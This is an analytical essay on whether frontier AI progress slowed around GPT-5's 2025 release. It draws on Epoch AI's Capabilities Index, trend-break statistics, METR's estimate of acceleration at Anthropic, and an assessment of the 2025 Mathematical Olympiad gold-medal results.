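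In practice, nobody knows the slopes in advance, and one shared model isn't enough to estimate them. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate 253 numbers, about five scores for each. It left out any model with results on fewer than four benchmarks. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the steady rise in estimated abilities over time isn't built into the method.

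A jump on a single benchmark can mislead because benchmarks have different slopes. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, the predecessor of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Both have an estimated difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 would go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a gain more than twice as large for the same progress.

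The equation also shows how a simple average can make steady progress look like a slowdown. Suppose an average covers three tests with difficulties of 130, 140 and 150 and slopes of 0.1, and the best model improves by ten points a year, from 130 to 170. The average rises from 30% to 50%, 70%, 85% and then 94%. Its yearly gains shrink from about 20 percentage points to about 8, even though ability rises at a constant rate. Adding harder tests gives the average room to rise again, but the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones.

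### Two fixed points

Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. The data therefore can't determine where zero falls on the scale or how big a point is. Epoch AI fixed both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

GPT-5's score of 150 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. If GPT-5 had been weaker, it would still have scored 150, but each point would have stood for a smaller improvement. Epoch AI explains that the absolute value of a slope on this scale is meaningless, but a change in the slope shows that progress sped up or slowed down.

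When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that five points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. The paper tested this link by fitting it on about 60% of the models METR had measured and checking it on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, even though it did not include METR's tasks.

### The pace before and after GPT-5

Nobody could consult the ECI during the August argument. Epoch AI (2026), in its review of the previous year, dates the launch to October 2025, and the paper followed later in the autumn. The rates below come from a still later version, which Epoch AI calculated from data of 1 September 2026:

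rate = (new score − old score) × 365 / days between releases

| Step | Points gained | Days | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (142.7) to o3 (147.1) | 4.4 | 120 | 13 |
| o3 to GPT-5 (150.0) | 2.9 | 113 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5 Pro (150.3) | 0.3 | 61 | 2 |
| GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro (153.1) | 3.1 | 103 | 11 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1) | 5.1 | 126 | 15 |

Taken at face value, the figures in the table show frontier progress slowing by more than a quarter between o3 and GPT-5, almost stopping until October and then picking up again. Both sides of the slowdown debate can find support in these figures, but most of that support does not hold up once the error bars are considered.

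Epoch AI's 90% interval for o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5. GPT-5 has no interval because it is one of the fixed points, so o3's interval expresses the uncertainty about the distance between the two. GPT-5 scored 4.7 points higher than o3 if o3's true score is at the bottom of its range, and 1.5 points higher if it is at the top. Those gains equal 15 and about 5 points a year. The table gives 9.5 points a year, but the true pace could have been faster than the 13 points a year from o1 to o3, or less than half as fast.

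The measured rate also depends on the starting model. In June 2025, OpenAI released o3-pro, a version of o3 that uses more inference compute and scored slightly higher. GPT-5 came out 58 days after o3-pro and scored 2.5 points higher, a rate of 16 points a year.

Epoch AI also drew a straight line through the scores of the reasoning models that had set records. The line rises 14 points a year and reaches 150.1 on GPT-5's release date, almost exactly GPT-5's score. o3 scored more than a point above the line's value of 145.7 on its own release date. In METR's data, too, o3 was above the trend and GPT-5 was close to it. Epoch's line includes GPT-5 and models released up to June 2026, so it isn't an independent forecast and couldn't have been drawn in 2025.

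The evidence for a slowdown was strongest in October 2025. Using data from that autumn, the paper scored o1 at 2.28, o3 at 2.51 and GPT-5 at 2.65, on a scale where one unit equals about 24 ECI points. Progress was therefore roughly 17 ECI points a year from o1 to o3 and 11 from o3 to GPT-5. GPT-5 Pro, released on 7 October, added almost nothing. A reader could fairly have said then that the frontier had advanced more slowly since April than over the winter, and had barely moved since August.

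But that reader could not have confidently called it a plateau. In the later data, GPT-5 Pro's interval runs from 148.9 to 152.5, which is consistent with anything from a slight decline to a gain of 15 points a year. Two months with little gain are also not unusual on this index. GPT-4 stayed on top from March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus narrowly passed it almost a year later. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes that as the longest any model has held the lead, and progress was much faster afterwards.

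By the end of December 2025, Epoch AI's index no longer supported the case for a stall. It then scored Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November, at 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That score implied a gain of 14 points a year since GPT-5, and even the bottom of the interval implied more than 5 points a year. GPT-5.2 Pro was also out by then but not yet in the table. Its later score confirms that the frontier had caught up with the trend line. GPT-5 Pro had been below the line by about two points, or eight weeks of progress.

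The paper also found that GPT-4 scored about 0.6 units higher than GPT-3, and GPT-5 about 1.0 units higher than GPT-4. The larger second gain agrees with METR's revised figures, but I would not rely on this result. The paper warns that its estimates for the earliest models are especially unreliable, and it used a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, which probably makes the first gain look smaller.

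### Does the mix of benchmarks produce the result?

Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, but others might choose differently. To test how much this choice matters, the paper recalculated the trend 100 times, dropping benchmarks at random each time. The median rate was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. The trend therefore doesn't depend on a few benchmarks, but this test can't detect a bias that most of them share.

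Mathematics is the most likely source of such a bias. Of the five benchmarks that Epoch AI runs itself, three test mathematics, one programming and one science. According to the paper, its collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Models were improving unusually fast at contest mathematics in 2024 and 2025, so this lean probably makes recent progress look faster than it was across all kinds of work.

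A single number also hides differences between models. The equation predicts scores well on most benchmarks, but Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had more than twice GPT-5's time horizon on METR's original tasks, but its ECI score of 149.97 tied GPT-5's. Google and OpenAI set the records on the index that autumn. Someone who cared mainly about programming agents would have dated the end of the lull to Opus 4.5, and someone who followed the ECI would have dated it to Gemini 3 Pro, six days earlier.

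Epoch AI has since added separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, but they are of limited use for comparing progress across skills in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, each index also fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so all of them show the same 20-point gain between those two models, even if one skill improved much faster than another. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an independent rebuild, splits ability into four dimensions. In its results, by summer 2026 models had passed every human comparison group on scientific knowledge and reasoning but were only just reaching the level of skilled generalists on agentic tasks.

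A more basic complaint is that equal gains on the ECI may not represent equal gains in capability. The essay *General capability* likens the ECI to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The paper's own checks don't rule this out. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fit the data as well as the S-shaped curve did, so the data don't show which shape is right. The problem is smaller for the 2025 dispute than for long comparisons, because the models from o1 to GPT-5.2 Pro span only about 12 points.

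### Training aimed at the tests

If companies train models to do well on well-known benchmarks, the index will rise faster than general ability. The paper tested for this by comparing two groups of recent benchmarks: nine on which at least one major developer had published a score, and ten on which none had. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, which is less than three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps of similar size (the average p-value was 0.22), so the difference could easily be due to chance.

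This is reassuring about the trend over several years, but much less so about GPT-5. On the ECI scale, 0.12 units is almost three points, as large as the gap between o3 and GPT-5. The test also averages over models, so it can't show whether newer ones benefited more, which would distort the measured pace of progress. A published score is only a rough sign that a company trained for a benchmark.

Selective reporting is easier to deal with. Epoch AI takes some scores from developers, who may publish only favorable ones, but it also uses results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, which appear whether or not they are favorable.

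### Scores that move afterwards

Epoch AI estimates all abilities, difficulties and slopes together, so a new result for one model can shift the score of another. Difficulty estimates for the hardest tests are especially uncertain at first, because the data barely constrain them while every model scores near zero. According to the paper, its difficulty estimates for the newest tests are probably too high. The index's upper fixed point was originally GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Epoch AI moved it to GPT-5 at high effort and later replaced the paper's least-squares fit with a Bayesian one.

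The table shows what these revisions did to the rates, in ECI points per year:

| Step | Paper, autumn 2025 | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 to o3 | 17 | 14 | 13 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 11 | 10 | 9.5 |
| o1 to GPT-5 | 14 | 12 | 11 |
| o3-pro to GPT-5 | not given | 8 | 16 |
| GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro | not given | 14 | 11 |

The rate from o3-pro to GPT-5 doubled because o3-pro's score fell by 1.2 points, which is enough to turn a slowdown into a speed-up over a period of only 58 days. The rate from o1 to GPT-5, which covers almost eight months, changed by less than a fifth. In all three versions, the step from o3 to GPT-5 was slower than the one from o1 to o3. Rankings are even more stable. When Epoch AI added older models and recalculated everything in December 2025, Claude 3 Haiku moved the most, from 97th place to 102nd.

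## Did the pace of progress change, and when?

Testing whether the pace of progress changed requires a series of scores, because comparing two models shows only how far the frontier moved between them. Analysts fit several curves to the series and compare how closely each one matches. A straight line represents a constant pace, a line with a bend represents a sudden change, and a curve that steepens represents gradual acceleration.

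A more flexible curve always fits past data at least as well as a simpler one, because it can take the simpler curve's shape. Analysts can account for this by penalising a curve for each extra adjustable number, or by fitting the curves to part of the data and checking which one best predicts the rest. Epoch AI used penalties in an analysis of data up to December 2025 and tested predictions in a larger study in April 2026, so neither result was available in August 2025.

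### A bend in 2024

The first analysis starts in December 2021 and includes 17 models that set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates for a bend in the trend and, for each one, fitted two straight lines that meet there. The best fit put the bend on 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast.

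Two standard criteria weigh a curve's fit against its complexity, and a lower value is better on both:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters (two for the single line, four for the bent one), n is the number of data points, and L measures how probable the data are under the fitted curve.

| | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 48.8 | 50.4 |
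| Two lines with a bend | 43.6 | 47.0 |

The difference of 5.2 in AIC favours the bend by e^(5.2/2), or about 13.5 to 1, and BIC favours it by 5.7 to 1. When Epoch AI repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamples of the records, AIC favoured the bend in 90% of them and BIC in about 80%. These results are good evidence for a bend, but not overwhelming. Both criteria count the date of the bend as one ordinary parameter, although searching thousands of dates makes it easier to find a bend by chance.

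The size and date of the change are less certain than its existence. The 90% intervals run from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. On METR's original tasks, the same kind of analysis showed a 40% acceleration in October 2024, and METR's later revision further shortened the estimates of recent doubling times.

Epoch AI noted that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. But OpenAI released its first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, after the end of the interval for the ECI. The method can partly explain the mismatch in dates, because it fits two lines that have to meet and so can't represent a jump. If reasoning models started with a jump and then improved faster, the best-fitting bend would come before the jump. In Epoch AI's September 2026 figures, the line through record-setting reasoning models starts 4.7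 points above the line through earlier models. The two lines cross in February 2024 when extended backwards.

A dating problem may also have moved the estimated bend earlier. The first analysis dated Gemini 1.5 Pro's score of 132.3 to May 2024, but in the later figures the May version scores 127.2 and a September version scores 132.7.

Still, progress in models without reasoning may have sped up first. The frontier rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus almost a year later. Over the following year, non-reasoning models gained 11 points, ending with GPT-4.5. The small gain in the first year depends heavily on GPT-4's score of 126.2, which has an interval from 120.8 to 130.1. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 121.9. If the original's true score was closer to that, progress in 2023 was faster than it looks and the later acceleration was smaller.

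### Four measures and eight curves

The April 2026 study tested the finding on four measures. Epoch AI used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's revised time horizons, an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another it built from the second version of WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fitted eight curves to each:

| Curve | Form | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
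| Global linear | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | A possible jump and a new pace with reasoning models |
| Piecewise linear | One line, with or without a bend | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slowly growing pace |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steadily growing pace |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Growing pace, with p above 1 |
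| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Pace that grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Growth that reaches infinity on a definite date |

On the logarithm of METR's horizons, the last five curves would mean that the doubling time itself was shrinking.

Epoch AI then tested how well each curve would have predicted later scores using only the data available at the time. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured how far the predictions were from the later scores. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and measured the errors again, repeating this until the end of the series. Before comparing the curves, it had chosen the average error over the following six months as its main test.

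Companies also release models more often than they used to, which can make progress look faster. To check for this, Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, one of which filled in daily values between records so that periods with many releases didn't count for more. Its main conclusions held in all four. It also repeated the comparisons with individual points or blocks of data removed, to see whether a different curve would fit the data best.

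Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress accelerated rather than following a single straight line from 2023 onward. The best curve across all three was the reasoning split, in which reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smooth upward curves also predicted well on individual measures. The study therefore shows that progress sped up, but it can't establish whether the pace changed once or kept rising.

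The split also had an advantage over the other curves because it uses Epoch AI's labels for which models reason, while they use only release dates. Nobody could have drawn the second line in mid-2024. This matters little for describing what happened, but it means the split's success doesn't show that a forecaster could have seen the change coming.

WeirdML was the exception. A single straight line predicted its scores best, with no sign of acceleration. Its tasks involve writing code that a program can score, so automatic checking alone isn't enough to speed up progress. Epoch AI suggests that the test's restrictions matter, because models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such work. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.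 The result is therefore only weak evidence that the acceleration was narrower than the ECI suggests.

The three measures that showed progress speeding up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

### What sped progress up, and could it last?

Reasoning models, heavier reinforcement learning and greater inference compute all arrived within a few months of each other, so the date of the change can't show which of them caused it. Data published much later at least make it possible to separate their effects from those of pre-training.

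Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text before it goes through reinforcement learning, so a lower loss is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's losses in November 2026 and proposed using them to set common limits on development. Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, shared Anthropic's own losses but objected that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists losses beside scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI:

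| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 lowered the loss about 14 times as much as o3 did and gained only ten points. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. According to oaoage, three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

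These figures are strong evidence that the acceleration came from what companies did after pre-training. Newport was therefore largely right about the source of the gains, but they were larger than his argument implied, at least on tests like these.

The speed-up might be temporary. Companies had used so little reinforcement learning that expanding it at first took little extra compute. If pre-training takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes one, ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 units to 110. Another tenfold increase raises it to 200, and a third to 1,100. If each tenfold increase brings a similar gain, progress is fast during the first two steps and then slows to the rate at which the company can expand its total compute.

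By the summer of 2025, xAI may have reached the point where scaling up reinforcement learning further would take a lot of compute. In its notes on training compute, Epoch AI estimates that o3's reinforcement learning used about 10% as much compute as its pre-training. A slide from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 implied about 100% for that model, yet Grok 4 scored about the same as o3 on the ECI. On this argument, progress at the frontier should have started to slow soon afterwards.

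Progress had not slowed by June 2026. Epoch AI's update finds that the frontier had advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, and that a straight line fits the period well. Reinforcement learning kept producing gains for almost a year after Grok 4. Companies may have found cheaper methods, or some may have had more room to expand it than xAI did. The objection could still prove right later.

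On GPT-5's release date, the reasoning line was 11.7 points above where the non-reasoning line would have been. A one-time jump at the start accounts for 4.7 of those points, or 40%. The other 60% came from faster improvement over the eleven months after that jump.

### Was mid-2025 slower than early 2025?

So far the comparison has been between 2024–25 and 2022–23. Many people disappointed by GPT-5 were asking a different question, whether progress had slowed since the winter.

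Epoch AI's April 2026 study was not designed to find such a drop. Its five smooth curves can only stay straight or bend upwards, and the reasoning split fits one constant pace to all progress since the first reasoning models. Only the piecewise line can bend downwards, and it allows only one bend in the whole series.

The simplest check is to count how many points the frontier gained in each half-year. With Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, the answer depends on when the half-years begin:

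| Period | Points gained | Period | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 4.8 | November 2024–April 2025 | 10.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 7.6 | May–October 2025 | 3.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 7.4 | November 2025–April 2026 | 11.4 |

In the left column, progress was slowest in early 2025 and faster afterwards. In the right column, it was slowest in the middle of 2025, when the gain was less than a third of that in the half-year before or after. Both columns use the same scores. They differ because o1 came out just before the new year and o3 in April, so moving the boundary by two months moves a large gain from one period to another. A steady pace of 14 points a year would add about 7 points every half-year.

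The right-hand column gives the strongest evidence for a slowdown, because a gain of 3.2 points in half a year is close to the old pace of non-reasoning models. But that period starts just after o3, which was 1.4 points above the trend line, and ends with GPT-5 Pro, which was 2.1 points below it.

GPT-5's score was on the trend line. The frontier fell below the line in the autumn, and in mid-November, just before Gemini 3 Pro's release, it was 3.7 points below. The gap had been larger in mid-December 2024, at 4.3 points, just before o1's release. Gaps of this size seem to be a normal result of progress arriving in separate releases. GPT-5 Pro's score was barely within the 90% range that Epoch AI calculated for a new record at that date.

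By December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro had brought the frontier back to the trend line. Mid-2025 now looks like a shallow dip that began around o3 and was deepest in October and November, too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. If the underlying pace did fall, it fell only briefly, or the frontier would have stayed behind the line. Nobody could have known this in August 2025, because GPT-5 alone was compatible with a slowdown that was just beginning.

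The frontier stalled again in the summer of 2026. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June, and no model had beaten it by mid-August, when the trend line had reached 164.5. The pause began in June, the month in which Ge and colleagues had used their model to project that reasoning would pass its inflection point. Later evidence makes a plateau unlikely. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were progressing fast on skills used in AI research, though those skills were also getting harder to measure.

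### Did Anthropic speed up again in late 2025?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that progress sped up later, at least at one company. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

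The estimate relies largely on the AECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a plausible range from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

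METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI helping with the research, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even researchers at METR and Anthropic, who had that evidence, were very unsure how to interpret it.

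In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist proposed a simpler explanation: the industry's acceleration in 2024 was OpenAI's, because OpenAI was setting most of the records. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. On this view, each company sped up once, perhaps for the same reason, when it began using reinforcement learning for reasoning on a large scale, rather than the whole frontier speeding up twice.

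Epoch AI's public scores are consistent with this. Anthropic's best score rose by 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by 22 points a year from there to Claude Fable 5. Most of the difference comes from Fable 5. If the second period ends instead at Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days earlier, the rate is only 16 points a year. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replotted METR's chart and also found that the data fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models and a smaller increase in the underlying rate, to 1.63 times the previous one.

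The choice between these explanations matters most for forecasts. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, warns that if AI-driven acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If Anthropic was only catching up with a change OpenAI had made earlier, there is less reason to expect its pace to keep doubling.

The choice matters much less for the dispute over GPT-5. METR's slower baseline period includes the whole summer of 2025, so under either explanation that summer looks slow compared with 2026, but a later acceleration doesn't mean that progress had slowed at the time.

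Anthropic's models show a lull on the ECI in mid-2025. They gained 2.6 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February to Claude Opus 4.1 in August, or 6 points a year, after gaining 7.5 points in the four months before February. But METR's original tasks show no lull between the same two models, whose time horizon rose from 56 minutes to 114 in the figures Epoch AI lists, doubling in a little over five months.

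## What did the July 2025 Mathematical Olympiad results show?

Much of the evidence for faster progress since 2024 comes from tasks whose answers a program can check. Proofs written in ordinary language are harder to check. Less than three weeks before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported that their experimental models had written such proofs and would have earned a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

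### How the contest works

The IMO is the most prestigious mathematics competition for school students. The July 2025 contest was held in Australia and had 630 contestants from 110 countries. On each of two days, they had four and a half hours to solve three problems, working alone with only pen and paper.

Experts mark each of the six solutions from 0 to 7, so a perfect score is 42. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) explained before the contest that markers give partial credit sparingly and that a correct answer without a proof earns at most one point. In the AIME competition, by contrast, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and nobody reads the working.

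Medals depend on rank, with gold for roughly the top 8%, so the score needed for gold changes with the difficulty of the problems. That cutoff was 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025, when about one contestant in nine reached it.

### The two gold-medal scores

On 19 July, Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, announced that an unnamed reasoning model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points. According to the announcement, quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. OpenAI had not officially entered the competition, so it chose its own graders. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently and then agreed on a score.

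Google announced its result two days later. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the company's model also solved five problems for 35 points. IMO coordinators marked the proofs by the same criteria they used for students' proofs. They confirmed the solutions were correct but did not check how the system had produced them.

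DeepMind had also attempted the 2024 problems with two systems built for mathematics. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry.

| | DeepMind, 2024 | DeepMind, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Advanced Gemini Deep Think | Unnamed reasoning model |
| Problems solved | 4 | 5 | 5 |
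| Score | 28 | 35 | 35 |
| Score needed for gold | 29 | 35 | 35 |
| Language | Formal, after experts translated the problems | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Time | Two to three days | 4.5 hours per session | 4.5 hours per session |

The 2024 systems missed gold by one point, so the change of medal is weak evidence of progress. The last two rows of the table show a bigger difference. The 2025 models read the official problems and wrote their proofs without translation, within the time students get.

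The companies left out many details of how their models were prepared and run. Google's Deep Think explores several solutions in parallel and combines them. Google trained this version on theorem-proving data, gave it a collection of good solutions to other problems, and added general tips on IMO problems to its instructions. OpenAI said its model used general-purpose techniques and reasoned for hours. Neither company disclosed how much computation it had used.

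The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such results with each other, or with the students', when companies choose their own test conditions. He pointed out that a team of six students would do much better if they could all work on the same problem and submit only their best solution, which is similar to parallel thinking. A company can also choose not to report its result if its model fails.

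### What people had expected

Shortly before the contest, traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, thought an AI was slightly less likely than not to win gold. They put the chance at 38% in one market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, and 45% in a larger one, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Both markets allowed proofs in formal languages such as Lean, so the implied chance that a language model would win gold writing in English was lower. In a much smaller market, *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, traders put the chance that an already public model would win gold at 12%.

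A commenter in the forum thread *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025) recalled that one prediction market had fallen from about 85% to 40% over the year. Traders had reason to be pessimistic, because in March the leading language models had scored under 5% on the USAMO, an American contest with the same format as the IMO. Companies had mostly used reinforcement learning on problems with short answers, which taught models to find the right number but not to justify it.

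Models had improved on proofs by July. Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, judged that the best released language models could solve two of the six USAMO problems, and Google had said in May that Deep Think could solve a third. Burnham gave a 60% chance that a language model would solve three problems at the IMO, and a 70% chance that an AlphaProof-like system would win gold, mainly because such systems can carry out long calculations. A language model solved five problems, which was a clear surprise given these estimates.

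### How released models did on the same problems

MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tests models on new competition problems soon after their release, before companies can train on them. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports the project's results for the 2025 IMO. Each model attempted every problem four times, and two human judges marked each proof without knowing which model had written it.

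For each attempt, the model wrote 32 proofs, compared them in pairs as in a knockout tournament, and submitted the winner. One of the human judges, after looking at some of the unfiltered proofs, estimated that scores would have been below 10% without this selection.

| Model | Average on four answer-only contests | IMO 2025 score (of 42) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 16.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 13.3 |
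| Grok 4 | 90% | 5.0 |

None of the models reached the 19 points needed for bronze. Grok 4 almost matched GPT-5 on contests that grade only the final answer, but it scored less than a third of GPT-5's score on proofs. This was partly because many of its first responses gave an answer with hardly any explanation.

In July, Gemini 2.5 Pro led MathArena's results with about 13 points. GPT-5 scored 16 after its release in August. OpenAI's progress looks large on this test because o3 scored only 7, but the top score rose by less than three points. The test has only six problems, too few to tell whether even that smaller gain was real.

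### Were the problems too easy to show much?

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), published the day GPT-5 came out, made the main argument against treating the gold medals as evidence of a breakthrough. Burnham, who wrote it, relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, in which a higher rating means a problem is harder for people.

| Problem | Subject | Chen's rating | What the experimental models did |
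|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved it with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Ground through it |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved it much as people do |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved it much as people do |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved it much as people do |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Did not find the answer |

An IMO usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. The 2025 exam had only one hard problem, and Chen has given just two others since 2000 such a high difficulty rating. No problem was rated between 25 and 50, so a model that could solve everything rated up to 30 would have scored 35 points, the same as a model that could solve everything up to 45. AlphaProof had already solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, and Deep Think had solved one rated 30 in May 2025. Burnham concluded that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could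 already solve, and that failing on the sixth ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

Burnham had given a 5% chance that a language model would either solve Problem 3 or Problem 6, normally the hardest of each day, or show real creativity. Both companies' models solved Problem 3, but it was unusually easy that year. The outcome he had thought unlikely therefore happened for much the same reason that he found the result uninformative.

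The argument is weaker for problems that are easy for people but hard for AI. In MathArena's results, no released model averaged more than 2.3 of 7 points on Problem 1 or more than 0.3 on Problem 2. Whatever their difficulty ratings, these problems were still beyond released language models. AlphaGeometry 2 might well have solved Problem 2, but it could only do geometry.

### Problem 1, step by step

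Problem 1 concerns a triangle with n dots along each side, where n is a whole number of at least 3. The dots are the points (a, b) with positive whole-number coordinates for which a + b ≤ n + 1. Exactly n different straight lines must together cover every dot. A line is "sunny" if it isn't parallel to any side of the triangle, and the task is to find how many of the lines can be sunny.

The outline of the triangle contains 3n − 3 dots. A line that doesn't run along a side passes through at most two of them, so if none of the n lines ran along a side, they would cover at most 2n dots of the outline. When n is at least 4, 3n − 3 is larger than 2n, so at least one line has to run along a side.

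Now remove that line and the dots on it. What remains is a smaller triangle with n − 1 dots along each side and n − 1 lines covering it. The removed line wasn't sunny, so the number of sunny lines hasn't changed. You can repeat this until n is 3, which leaves six dots and three lines to check:

- If a line runs along a side, the other two lines have to cover the remaining three dots. One of them must go through two of those dots, which makes it parallel to a side, so at most one line is sunny.
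- If no line runs along a side, each line must cover exactly two dots. The only way to do this is to join each corner to the middle of the opposite side, and then all three lines are sunny.

The number of sunny lines can therefore be only 0, 1 or 3. Adding the side lines back shows that the same answers work for every larger n.

People find it obvious that removing a side leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. Chen's solution handles this step in a sentence, but both companies' models needed paragraphs of algebra. Burnham thought the models lacked spatial intuition and had used extra thinking time to work around this.

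Problem 3 needed less ingenuity than its place in the contest suggests. It gives a divisibility rule that holds for every pair of positive whole numbers, so a contestant can learn a lot by trying particular values, especially primes, which make the whole problem tractable. In Problem 6, by contrast, the natural first guess of 4,048 is far from the best possible answer. Finding the right number is hard, and proving that it is the best possible is much harder.

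### Proofs that no program checked

Burnham did think the models' reliability was new. They could submit only one solution per problem, and all five solutions were free of logical gaps. A model with a 50% chance of a complete proof on each problem would get all five right only about 3% of the time. It would need about an 87% chance on each to have an even chance of getting all five, since 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.5. The released models in MathArena's test fell far short of this, even after choosing their best proof from 32. Wei also said that OpenAI's model detected that it had no correct solution to Problem 6, which would make its other solutions easier to trust.

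The results matter to the slowdown debate because a METR researcher had guessed that fast progress would be limited to tasks a program can score. A program can check an AIME answer against the correct number, but in 2025 nobody had a reliable way to automatically grade proofs written in ordinary language. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's model, said the company had developed techniques to make language models much better at "hard-to-verify tasks".

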